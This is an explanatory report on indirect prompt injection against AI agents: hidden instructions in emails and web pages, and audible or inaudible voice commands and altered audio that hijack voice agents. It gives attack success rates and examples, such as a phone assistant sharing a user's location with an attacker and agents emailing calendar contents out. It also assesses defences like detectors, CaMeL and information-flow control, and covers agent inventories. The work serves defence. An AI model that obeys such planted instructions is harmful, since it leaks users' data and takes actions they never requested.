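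Much of the hidden text in phishing emails contains no instructions. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes more than a million retail-themed phishing emails padded with invisible filler to confuse ordinary filters. A researcher, Wescott, told IT Brew about similar emails with hidden passages on sportswear and a love story, apparently meant to make an AI filter classify the message as harmless. Wescott had seen "a few dozen" different cases in one week but said, "We did not see it work".

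The most useful check on the scale of the problem comes from Microsoft (2026), which runs email services and sells security products. Its analysts searched email for invisible characters, expecting to find hidden instructions to AI. Matches jumped on 9 February 2026, but the cause was finance-themed phishing that used the characters to get past filters. An early version of the search had also flagged some harmless emojis. Counting every email with invisible characters as a prompt injection would have wrongly suggested a large increase in attacks on AI.

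### Independent counts and evidence of loss

Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Barracuda and Sublime all sell protection against the attacks they describe. This is a good reason to discount phrases like "real-world impact", but a weaker reason to doubt that the pages and emails exist. Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler published the addresses of the sites they found, and the page selling running shoes is on both lists. The overlap helps to confirm the finding, but it also means readers can't add the companies' figures together, because they may have counted some of the same pages.

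Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a Google study that drew on a store of two to three billion crawled pages per month, including blogs, forums and comment sections. The study excluded social media and focused on static websites, so it would tend to miss text that a page's code adds after loading, a method Palo Alto Networks has found in use. Because the study covered only web pages, it also provides no evidence about attacks in email.

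In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. The company searched for a few stock phrases and verified ten cases. Like Lin's search of scientific papers, this method would miss attacks with unexpected wording. It would also flag articles that quote the phrases as a warning, so the verification matters.

Academics have also begun counting injections. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how common they are on the web, how they are delivered and what the people who plant them want. The paper, revised in November, lists site owners and contributors as well as adversaries among those who can plant instructions. That is a sensible starting point, because many of Palo Alto Networks' examples seem to come from people protecting or promoting their own websites.

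These counts don't measure harm. None of the four field reports identifies an agent that obeyed an injection outside a test, or anyone who lost money because of one. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in November that Proofpoint, another email security company, had not established that attackers were using such methods widely.

There may still be victims, because a successful attack may leave little trace of the agent's part in it. If an email agent had forwarded one of the $88,000 invoices and the accounts department had paid it, the company would have discovered what looked like an ordinary invoice fraud. To discover the agent's role, someone would have had to check its logs and then look for hidden text in the email.

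## Spoken and concealed instructions in audio

A spoken instruction can reach an agent without an email or web page. While the agent listens to its user, the microphone also picks up the television and anyone else nearby, so a stranger may only need to be within earshot. Speech also leaves no trace unless the device saved the recording, whereas an investigator can still find text hidden in an email or web page after a fraud.

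Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of security in voice agents, point out that an agent can hear a sentence correctly without knowing who said it, whether the speaker was addressing the agent, or whether that person has the authority to give the order. A visitor who says that someone should unlock the front door may be talking to the host. Even if the visitor is talking to the agent, they may not have the authority to have the door unlocked. A transcript without speaker labels makes this worse because it combines all the voices into one text.

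Attacks on voice assistants are older than LLM agents. In *DolphinAttack* (2017), researchers sent inaudible commands to seven speech-recognition systems, including Siri and Alexa, on 16 kinds of device. They started a FaceTime call on an iPhone and tampered with the navigation in an Audi. The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes a later detector that recognised such commands with 99% accuracy. These voice assistants could perform only a limited set of functions, and most of the attacks on them assumed that nobody else was speaking.

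### A second voice during the user's request

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that overlap with the user's speech. Their attacker is a bystander who knows nothing about the agent's model, instructions or tools and can only play sound near the device. The timing helps the attacker because the agent is already listening for a task. But the attacker's audio has to compete with the user's voice, and the agent has to treat it as an instruction instead of background noise.

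The AudioAgentSecurity benchmark contains 2,160 attack recordings made by ten methods. It covers eight scenarios, including smart homes, personal finance and navigation, and uses synthetic voices for both the user and the attacker. The tests covered eleven agents, each running on a different model with mock tools. In one case, the user asked the agent to turn up the air conditioning, and the agent turned off the burglar alarm. In another, the user wanted to pay a water bill, and the agent removed the limit on bank transfers.

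The ten methods fall into three classes according to what a person nearby would hear. The averages below give each method equal weight.

| What a person hears | Recordings | Average success, all 11 agents | Average success, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 432 | 76% | 89% |
| A sound that is hard to make out as words | 1,080 | 34% | 55% |
| Speech that the person is unlikely to follow, such as a foreign language | 648 | 57% | 80% |
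| All classes | 2,160 | 49.37% | 69.10% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average attack success rate of the eleven models. Success rates varied widely between methods, even within a class. Among methods using sounds that are hard to make out as words, one succeeded in less than 6% of attempts and another in more than 75%. A real attacker would choose a method that works, so the averages probably understate what a skilled attacker could achieve in the same test.

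Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest average, 26.95%, but that doesn't make it the safest choice, because it completed only 42% of users' requests when not under attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that often fails to carry out its user's requests will often fail to carry out an attacker's too. An earlier study, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (2025), also found that models which were better at following instructions tended to resist injected audio less well. A more capable model isn't necessarily more vulnerable, though, since models with stronger safety training tended to resist injected audio better.

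The wording of the injected commands mattered as well as the sound. Average success ranged from about 20% to 61%, depending on how the researchers framed the command. As with text, whether a model treats an instruction as genuine seems to depend partly on the instruction's style.

The attacks also disrupted the user's own task. On average, the agents completed 76% of users' requests without an attack and 25% with one. A user who asks for a weather forecast and doesn't get one can tell that something went wrong, but most people would probably assume the agent had misheard.

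Liu and colleagues caution that their success rates come from a sandbox, an isolated test environment that records which tools an agent calls. Real deployments might not all carry out the same actions. A banking app, for example, might ask for a fingerprint before changing a transfer limit. The researchers also used another model to help judge the results and acknowledge that its judgements may be biased.

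### In a room and on a real phone

The benchmark combined the voices digitally, so the researchers also played attacks through the air. With the sound source half a metre from the device, average success fell from 69% when the source faced the microphone to 28% when it was turned 90 degrees away. Inaudible attacks weakened fastest with distance. Foreign speech worked better at a distance, succeeding in ten of twelve tests, which covered three models at distances of two to five metres. The researchers present these results as individual cases, and there are too few to give a reliable rate.

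An attack that the user hears and understands is much less dangerous, because the user can stop the agent. To find out what people notice, Liu and colleagues recruited ten men and ten women from their own laboratory, aged 20 to 40, all with normal hearing. Each participant completed ten trials for each of the three classes, for 600 judgements. They asked a Doubao phone, a commercial handset whose AI assistant can operate apps, to check the weather and plan a route. They didn't know when an attack would come or what form it would take.

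Participants rarely noticed the inaudible commands, which still succeeded about 60% of the time. They often noticed the sounds that were hard to make out as words, so those attacks would work best in noisy places. With foreign speech and similar attacks, participants often heard a voice but didn't understand the command. Most users wouldn't be alarmed to hear a stranger speaking another language in a café.

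Volunteers in an experiment probably listen more carefully than ordinary users, which makes the results for inaudible commands more convincing. But 20 people from one laboratory can't represent the public, and the researchers note that sensitivity to very high sounds varies with age. The inaudible attacks also required specialised equipment, while someone could play foreign-language speech through an ordinary loudspeaker.

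The researchers describe one attack on the Doubao phone in detail. A user again asked about the weather and a route. The assistant turned on live location sharing in a map app and texted the link to the attacker's phone. This partly answers the doubt about the sandbox, because a product on sale carried out a harmful action using real apps. It doesn't show that the phone would make a payment, or that other phones would behave the same way. The account also describes the office as noisy in one passage and quiet in another, which matters because noise can both hide an attack and weaken it.

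Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the teams behind Doubao and Qwen before publication, but they don't report that either team confirmed or fixed the problem. Their description of the results as "realistic lower bounds" is too strong for tests on a few devices and conflicts with warnings elsewhere in the paper.

### Separating the voices

Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification, a proposed defence, relies on the attacker's command usually coming from a different source than the user's. It first separates the incoming sound into two tracks, one with the main voice and one with everything else. If the second track is loud enough to matter, the system compares the two to estimate whether they come from the same speaker. It then transcribes the second track to rule out laughter and other sounds without meaningful content. It blocks the input only if it finds meaningful speech from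 what seems to be a different person.

Users don't have to register their voices in advance, so the defence could work on a device that many people share. It detected up to 96% of attacks, depending on the attack method. Across all ten methods, it reduced the average success rate from 49% to about 14%. The rate fell from 76% to 18% for inaudible attacks, from 34% to 7% for sounds that are hard to make out as words, and from 57% to 23% for speech that people are unlikely to follow. The researchers compared the defence with warnings in the model's instructions on only one model, and the warnings helped less. One likely reason is that warnings take effect only after the model has received the mixed voices.

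The paper says the defence detects inaudible attacks especially well, but one of the two inaudible methods still succeeded 34% of the time with the defence on. If the system blocked everything it detected, a detection rate above 80% should have left a success rate below 20%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the attack success rates with the defence on are a better guide to how well it protects than the 96% figure.

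False alarms are a bigger obstacle to everyday use. The researchers added recorded background noise to 200 harmless requests for each setting. The defence wrongly flagged none at a station, one in street traffic, two on a bus and three in a park. In a cafeteria it flagged 28 (14%), and in a meeting where several people were talking it flagged 70 (35%).

If one in every 1,000 requests in such meetings were attacked, the defence would raise about 350 false alarms for each real attack, even if it missed no attacks. Users who saw that many warnings would soon learn to ignore them.

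Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask the user to confirm a suspicious request, but they accept that this would make the agent less convenient. If the agent accepts a spoken yes, the attacker could supply that too. A tap on a phone screen would be harder to fake, but some smart speakers have no screen.

The defence is also less reliable against an attacker who plays back a recording of the user or clones the user's voice, because the second voice would seem to be the user's.

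### Altered recordings and access to the model

An attacker can also hide an instruction in a recording without adding a voice. In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues steered two small chatbots by altering sounds as well as pictures. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach into a much more general attack called AudioHijack. The attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask. A user might ask an agent to summarise a meeting or identify a song, unaware that someone has tampered with the recording.

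AudioHijack normally requires white-box access to the model, which the bystander described by Liu and colleagues doesn't need. But AudioHijack can alter a recording so that it steers the model while the speech or music still sounds much the same. A defence that looks for a second speaker would probably miss the attack.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 13 open models, trying to induce six kinds of misbehaviour, including false answers, phishing links and unauthorised tool calls. Average success on requests that the attack had not been prepared for ranged from 79% to 96% across the kinds of misbehaviour. Altering 15 seconds of audio to make one model claim that it couldn't hear succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute clip, but 58% of the time in a ten-minute clip. Altering a longer passage recovered much of the loss.

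In one of the tool tests, the injected instruction was to read the user's calendar and email the contents to the attacker. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on Ultravox, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral Mini. The rate was lower on Voxtral Mini because it often asked for confirmation before sending the email, though it had already followed part of the instruction by then.

The researchers call the alterations imperceptible, but they relied on software measurements of sound quality, and no people took part in the experiments. The software compared the altered recordings with copies that already had echo added, rather than with the originals. A listener who knew the original might notice the echo, although few people would take it for an attack.

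Chen and colleagues tested commercial services by preparing recordings on open models and sending them to one hosted model from Microsoft and two from Mistral. The recordings triggered the unwanted tool calls in 58% of attempts on Microsoft's model, and in 65% and 41% on Mistral's. These rates overstate the attack's effectiveness because the researchers used only recordings that had already worked on the open models, and the services ran those same models or close relatives of them. Chen and colleagues say that the attack transfers poorly between unrelated model families, so their results don't show that it would work on a closed model from OpenAI or Google.

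Futurism's *The Quiet Place* makes the same point about access, but notes that many commercial systems are built on open models. Chen and colleagues told Microsoft and Mistral about the flaw. Microsoft acknowledged the findings in a statement to the magazine IEEE Spectrum, according to CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*. Futurism reports that Mistral didn't respond to the magazine.

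Adding examples of attacks to the model's instructions barely reduced most kinds of misbehaviour, and asking the model to review its own answer caught only 28% of attacks. A check on the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the input, caught 93%, but this fell to 69% when attackers adapted to it. Only an organisation with access to the model's internals could run this check, so a company that rents a model would depend on its provider to do so.

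*Sirens' Whisper*, a USENIX Security paper, reports covert audio attacks that work on commercial models without access to their internals. In its tests, listeners couldn't distinguish the attacks from background sound, and up to 94% of attempts on commercial models avoided a refusal. These were jailbreaks, which try to get past a model's safety training, so the figure doesn't measure how often an agent would misuse a tool. The paper says the same channel could also carry prompt injections.

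### Who may give which order

A defence that blocks every voice except the user's would also block useful remarks. *Still Between Us?* (2026), a benchmark of interruptions, includes corrections, extra details, practical obstacles and better suggestions among the remarks that an assistant should use. If one person asks for a table on Monday and another says that the restaurant is closed on Mondays, the agent should take that into account, but the remark doesn't give the second person authority to cancel the booking.

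*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle such distinctions when nobody is attacking them. The researchers work at Boson AI, which makes voice models. They included newer commercial models than Liu and colleagues did and used synthetic conversations between two or three people. In 96 English conversations, one person asked for an action that was under another person's control, for example as the account's owner. That second person had approved it, rejected it or remained undecided, so the agent had to act, refuse or check, respectively.

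GPT Realtime 2.1, at its highest reasoning setting, handled 86.5% of these cases correctly, compared with 79.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 76.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the best model failed in about one case in seven, although the cases involved no deception. Some failures may have been refusals of approved actions, so the failure rates don't measure how often a model obeyed the wrong person.

Better voice recognition would fix only some of these mistakes. Xiong and colleagues repeated the authority tests, and a set of tests about keeping secrets, with written transcripts that labelled each speaker. The two Gemini models still failed 10% to 22% of the cases. When the person in control had expressed no view, open models went ahead anyway in 29% of cases with audio and 33% with transcripts.

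Models also responded when nobody had spoken to them. In conversations cut off before anyone addressed the assistant, Gemini 3.1 Pro responded 21.5% of the time, GPT Realtime 2.1 28.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 48.2%. An agent that treats other people's conversation as a request could do harm even without an attacker.

The same models were poor at picking up ordinary background speech. Even when that speech was louder than the main conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught the relevant detail in 62.5% of cases, compared with 98.5% for human listeners. The high success rates in Liu and colleagues' tests came from recordings prepared to compete with the user's voice. A casual remark made nearby is therefore much less likely to hijack an agent than a recording made for the purpose.

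A shared assistant also has to keep track of speakers over time. *VoxPrivacy* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, describes one user telling the assistant something in private and another asking about it hours later. Checking the voice at each request would require everyone to register in advance. Keeping each person's history separate would protect the secret but prevent a family from planning a trip together through the assistant.

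Sometimes the attacker is the agent's own user. *Aegis* (2026) tested voice agents for banking, IT support and logistics against users who tried to get past identity checks or obtain private data. Restricting the agents to database queries effectively reduced both risks without requiring the agents to judge whether a user was honest. It didn't stop users from wasting the agents' resources or gaining privileges they shouldn't have.

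Authority also depends on the action and the circumstances. *From Intent to Action* (2026), a benchmark for voice commands in cars, gives a model the command, information about its speaker and source, the state of the vehicle and the available tools. A request to unlock the doors might be acceptable in a parked car, but might need confirmation if the system hasn't verified the speaker. At highway speed the model should refuse, even if the voice belongs to the car's owner.

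## Defences: detecting injected instructions and limiting what they can do

Many of the defences described so far look for signs of an attack, such as hidden text in a PDF or a second speaker in a recording. If they miss an attack, the injected instructions reach an agent that still has all its usual tools. Limits on what the agent can do still apply after a miss, because they don't depend on detecting the attack. For example, a car that keeps its doors locked at highway speed doesn't have to work out whether a command to unlock them is genuine. However, such limits can also stop the agent from doing useful work.

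### A detector that examines pixels and text

*MPIDetector* (Li and Li, 2026) turned ordinary multimodal models into detectors without retraining them. Li and Li gave each model instructions, four examples (two harmless inputs and two attacks) and the text or image to check. The model returned a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious, with its reasons. They counted "suspicious" as malicious.

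For text and ordinary images, the model looked for attempts to manipulate an AI system, including hidden writing. Li and Li designed a stricter procedure for screenshots, aimed at the Duke University attack, which steers a browser agent with altered pixels rather than words. The model first examined the pixels for odd grain or tints, ignoring the page's content. It then read the text and buttons to work out the page's apparent purpose, and compared the two sets of findings. For example, noise all over a plain university home page would be suspicious because nothing in the content explains it.

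Li and Li tested three models on 3,902 samples, most of them from an existing benchmark of attacks on web agents.

| Result | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Doubao-seed-1.6-flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text attacks caught, of 210 | 210 | 150 | 180 |
| Harmless texts flagged, of 120 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Image attacks caught, of 2,000 | 1,978 | 1,938 | 1,726 |
| Altered screenshots caught, of 500 | 499 | 417 | 335 |
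| Harmless images flagged, of 1,072 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the researchers used their standard image instructions instead of the stricter procedure, the results on altered screenshots fell to 66% for Gemini, 12% for Doubao and 10% for Qwen.

Gemini's excellent score of 499 out of 500 was against a known attack, with instructions that told the model which tints and noise patterns to look for. Li and Li didn't test attackers who knew this and tried to avoid them. Other defences have done badly in tests of that kind. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which attacks got past a combination of two defences every time, and past 12 others about as easily. The detector is also a language model reading the attacker's content, so an attacker could address it directly. Hidden text in some phishing emails already tries to do this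 with security filters.

The detector raised no false alarms on images, but 1,000 of the 1,072 harmless images came from a collection of yoga photos, so the test doesn't show how often it would flag a shopping site full of adverts and compressed pictures. The harmless texts, which included emails, comments and web text, were closer to what an agent reads. Gemini flagged a quarter of them, which would mean 20 false warnings a day for someone who received 80 harmless emails. Doubao flagged none of the harmless texts but missed 29% of the attacks.

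A simple filter that combined OCR with a list of suspicious phrases caught 88% of the attack images with no false alarms, slightly better than Qwen, so many of the images were probably easy to spot. Rewording the attacks could defeat the filter.

Li and Li acknowledge that running a large model on every input adds delay and computation, which could be a problem for agents that read many pages quickly. They don't give figures for either.

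### Keeping untrusted content out of the plan

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system designed on the assumption that an attacker's email may fool any model that reads it. CaMeL uses one model to plan and another to read, an arrangement Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

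1. The planning model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The planning model never sees this answer.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records that the address came from an email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the software checks whether the address is one the user trusts. If not, it can ask for approval.

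An injection in the email can't add a step, such as forwarding the whole inbox, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the email. The injection can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. Willison's original design had no protection against this, and CaMeL adds it by recording where each value came from.

Keeping such records is a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps: label every piece of data, carry the labels over to anything derived from it, and check them before each tool call. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and anything derived from two sources may be read only by those on both lists.

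Suppose Alex's agent has read an email from Priya containing sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. The permitted readers of a reply based on both emails are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent can't send the reply to Marco without Alex's approval. This prevents a leak even though nobody has attacked the agent.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built around two main rules. Untrusted data must not influence a consequential action, such as a payment, and information may go only to people who are allowed to read it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, FIDES stopped every attack when given suitable rules, but attacks succeeded with the checks turned off.

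*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, for a simplified programming language, that changing untrusted data cannot change any value the system treats as trusted. A detector can't offer this guarantee, but the guarantee holds only if the labels are right. Microsoft released an experimental version of FIDES in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that if a developer forgets to label a tool, the system treats its output as trusted.

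*The Framing Gap* (2026) compared training a model to resist injections with using separate models for planning and reading. Attacks that presented their requests differently succeeded 32.5% of the time against the trained model and never against the separate models.

### What separation costs

Separation works best when the user's request already determines the steps. An agent can send a colleague a summary of three emails without its planning model reading them, but to complete the tasks due today on a to-do list, the planning model has to learn what they are. FIDES can limit an attacker's influence to one bit of information by having the quarantined model answer only yes or no, but one bit isn't enough to describe an open-ended task.

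Kolluri and colleagues report that limits of this kind can reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair because real agents without such limits often need a person to approve every consequential action. In tests with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent without labels needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32, and using FIDES reduced it to 19, with similar completion rates. Their own design, which tells the planning model about the rules, raised the share of tasks completed with no approvals from 24% to 59%.

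This defence reduces performance more for computer-use agents, which normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program in advance, with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could still mislead it within the plan, for example by disguising an advert as a cookie notice to lead it to their website.

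Defences on individual agents can also fail when the agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL. One agent included database text containing an injection in its instructions to another. The second agent treated the injection as its user's request and emailed job applicants' details to an outside address. In a wider set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it. Also keeping instructions separate from data when agents communicated reduced the rate to zero.

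### Evidence for each tool call

An agent can do harm without following an injected instruction. If its model mistakes a page for the user's bank site, for instance, it may enter a password there. In *Hallucination as Exploit*, Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) designed evidence-carrying agents to stop both mistakes like this and injections from leading to actions.

In one design, the model can propose an action, but nothing it writes counts as evidence that the action is safe. Each type of action has its own list of conditions. To send an email, for example, the recipient must be trusted, the content must match what the user wanted, and the rules must allow any attachment. Separate programs check these conditions using the page's code, OCR and the accessibility tree (a description of the page that browsers provide for screen readers). They issue certificates that record what they found, where,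 and whether the source is trusted. A final program, the gate, applies fixed rules to the certificates and allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. A certificate might confirm that an invoice contains the words "Pay Vendor A" but mark the invoice as an untrusted source, so the words alone can't authorise a payment.

In 200 constructed tasks, the gate stopped all 140 unsafe actions and allowed all 60 harmless ones. Half of the unsafe tasks involved injected instructions and half involved false beliefs. In a smaller test with a real browser, it stopped all 85 unsafe actions but referred 5 of 35 harmless ones (14%) to the user because it couldn't verify the website's address. People who visit many unfamiliar sites would probably get these referrals often.

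Zhang and colleagues also attacked the programs that issue the certificates. At first, 15% of 1,500 attacks got past the gate. After four fixes, none of 1,700 did, but removing one fix let every attack of one type through again. When only one program supplied the evidence, 40% of the false-belief attacks succeeded, so the cross-checking matters. In another simulation, attackers who could see each refusal and change their approach up to five times still failed. This test is better evidence than Li and Li provide for their detector, though Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't cover every new attack on the checking programs.

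Someone also has to write the correct conditions for each new tool. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to do this for 12 tools, it exactly reproduced only 46% of the conditions experts had listed. Automated repairs and a final expert review, which took less than a minute per tool, fixed the rest.

The researchers also used GPT-5.4 to judge whether proposed actions were safe, and it let 99% of the unsafe ones through. But another judge based on the same model, with different instructions, stopped all 40 unsafe actions in one test and 23 of 30 in a harder one. The instructions and test cases must therefore have made a large difference, so the first result doesn't show that detection in general can't work.

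### What detectors still do better

A company can put a detector in front of an existing product without redesigning it, whereas CaMeL needs separate models, labels and rules that someone has to maintain. A detector can also prevent harm that occurs without the agent using a tool. For example, hidden text in a phishing email could make an assistant describe the email as urgent. A detector might catch the hidden text, but a check on payments wouldn't correct the summary.

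Willison objects that stopping 99% of attacks is "a failing grade" in security, because attackers look for the 1% that gets through. This objection is convincing for an agent that can pay an $88,000 invoice. But for an assistant that only writes summaries, a detector that stopped 99% of attacks would be well worth having if false alarms were rare.

The simplest limit on action is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that sorts mail doesn't need a payment tool, and removing the tool requires no labels or certificates. Other restrictions make agents less useful. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes designs by 11 researchers that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, although that ability is much of what makes agents attractive.

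### An invoice with a changed bank account

Suppose a finance worker asks an agent to pay an $8,000 invoice that arrived by email as a PDF. It appears to come from a regular supplier, but a fraudster has altered it to redirect the payment. The fraudster might have replaced the supplier's account number on the page, or left the correct number visible and added hidden text that tells the agent to use another. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, describes the hidden-text attack as a risk for companies that use AI to process invoices.

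| Defence | False number printed on the page | False number in hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Probably misses it, since there is no instruction to find | May catch it in the extracted text, but not in a picture of the page |
| Read-only permission | Stops the agent from paying, but not from reporting the false number | Stops the agent from paying, but not from reporting the false number |
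| Check against supplier records | Catches it | Catches it |
| Person comparing the payment with the PDF | Misses it, because the numbers match | Catches it if the approval request shows the account number |

Read-only permission protects the company only if nobody relies on what the agent reports. An employee might copy a false number from the report into the banking system, or a payment program might import it automatically.

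The check against supplier records is the strongest of the four because it compares the number in the proposed payment with the one the company has on file, so it can catch a false number no matter how that number reached the agent. *NOMOS* (2026) tested a similar rule, which allows a payment only if the user named the recipient or the account has a record of dealing with them. An injection in a bill led the agent to attempt a $50 transfer to an attacker, but the rule blocked it.

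Such a check needs a reliable record. The company won't have one for a new supplier, and a fraudster it has already paid would pass a check based on past payments. If the agent can update supplier records from emails, an attacker might get it to change the account number on file first. The check would also block a genuine change of bank account until someone confirmed it by calling the supplier on the phone number in the company's records, not the one on the invoice.

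Fixing the agent's plan in advance, as CaMeL does, would not by itself stop the agent from paying a fraudulent invoice. If the plan is to pay the account on the invoice, the agent can follow it exactly and pay the fraudster. A strict rule against using untrusted data in payments would prevent this, but it would also block payment of every genuine invoice that arrives by email. A more practical rule would have the agent take the account number from the supplier's record and only the amount from the invoice. Evidence-carrying agents also need an outside record, because OCR would confirm that the false account number is printed on the page.

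### Approval without seeing what the model saw

Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping human confirmation for financial transfers even with their gate in place. In a test in *GreyZone* (2026), a note in an invoice led a banking assistant to select the wrong payee and then ask the user to confirm the payment. The run ended there, so no money moved and the attack didn't count as a success. In real use, the outcome would have depended on whether the user noticed the wrong name.

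The finance worker's decision is harder because the supplier's name and the amount are correct. A request that shows only those details gives the worker no reason to refuse. If the request also shows the account number, the worker can compare it with the PDF and detect the hidden version of the fraud, but not the printed one. To catch both, the worker also needs to see the supplier's account number on file.

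Ordinary software should also write the approval request, copying the details directly from the tool call. If the model writes it, an injection that changed the payment could change the description too. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where the data came from and whether it is trusted. "This account number came from an email and doesn't match our records" would be much more useful than "Approve payment?"

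Their own design lets a user mark a whole email as trusted, so that an agent can carry out ten tasks listed in it after one approval instead of ten. But a user who sees only the visible part of the email would also be approving any hidden instructions. To avoid this, the user would need to see what the model receives, as with image previews.

Even well-designed approval requests lose their value if people see too many. *A2AS* notes that employees can't be relied on to verify every invoice when there are many, and Kolluri and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead people to approve actions without thinking. If software first compared each account number with the supplier's record, staff would have to investigate only mismatches and new suppliers.

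## Keeping an inventory of agents and the inputs they accept

A company can apply these defences only to the agents it knows about. It also has to know what each one reads. If the finance department doesn't know that an agent opens invoices, nobody will check the account numbers on them. An agent inventory records an organisation's agents and their inputs, tools, permissions and owners. Many companies keep a list of software licences, and some list the AI models they pay for, but neither list would show which agents an outsider can reach.

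Suppose a company rents one model and uses it in two products. In the first, the model answers questions that employees type about holiday entitlement. In the second, it opens attachments that strangers email to the accounts department, then drafts payments. A list of models would show both products as one entry. A list of licences may omit the second product if an employee built it with software the company already had.

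Even the exact version of a model is a poor guide to an agent's risk. In Anthropic's browser tests, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 was far easier to hijack without the company's safeguards than with them. *Interagency AI agent guidance*, a summary of recent government advice by the law firm Reed Smith, describes systems in which each agent has its own model, input stream, tools, permissions, data sources and memory. An inventory therefore needs a separate entry for each agent, even if they all run on the same model.

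### What public guidance asks for

Of the main public inventory schemes, only the one for US federal agencies is law. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to publish an AI inventory every year, according to FedScoop. Agencies must report systems in development, in use and decommissioned, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that the Department of Defense is exempt. The inventories list AI use cases, so one entry could cover several agents with different inputs.

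The other schemes are voluntary. The most specific advice on agents is in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote together. The US agencies are CISA and the National Security Agency, which announced the advisory on 30 April 2026. The advisory recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and keeping a trusted registry that links every identity to an authorised role. It also advises organisations to compare the registry regularly with the agents that are running, and to deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it.

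That last step stops unregistered agents from logging in. But the advice on the registry covers identities, keys and roles, not the kinds of file an agent accepts or who can send them.

Govern 1.6 in the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for a way to inventory AI systems, with resources that match the organisation's risk priorities. NIST's *Govern* page describes the inventory as a database that may hold system documentation, source-code links, incident response plans and contact details. It suggests making a named person or team responsible and including every system, or at least the high-risk ones. A good inventory should let an organisation quickly find information such as how many models it has in use. The suggested contents don't include input types, tools or permissions, although an organisation can add them. NIST stresses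 that its suggestions are not a checklist, and it is revising the framework.

NIST's newer *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) comes closer to what an agent inventory needs. It says inventories should include models, programming interfaces, keys, agents and data, along with their integrations and permissions, but this advice is in the column on using AI for cyber defence. The column on securing an organisation's own AI systems mostly refers readers to standard practice. That seems backwards, since an agent that reads invoices needs this record at least as much as one that reads security alerts. The profile is only a preliminary draft, and NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public working session in May, mentions more than 1,400 comments on it.

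OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, takes a different approach in a paper published on 3 June 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), the paper's maturity framework compares the kind of agent an organisation has with how well the organisation governs it. The magazine lists six levels of adoption:

- AT0: tools that staff use without the organisation's knowledge or approval
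- AT1: assistants that a vendor builds into its product and fully controls
- AT2: AI platforms that work with the organisation's data but can't run arbitrary code
- AT3: agents that staff put together without programming
- AT4: agents that write and run code
- AT5: agents that the organisation builds itself

Governance runs from level 0, with no policies for agents, to level 3, with continuous monitoring and a way to stop an agent immediately. Level 2 requires formal policies, a named owner and human involvement in high-impact decisions. If governance is too weak for an agent, the organisation can invest in better controls or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are enough. Ariel Fogel, who co-led the paper, said most organisations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them.

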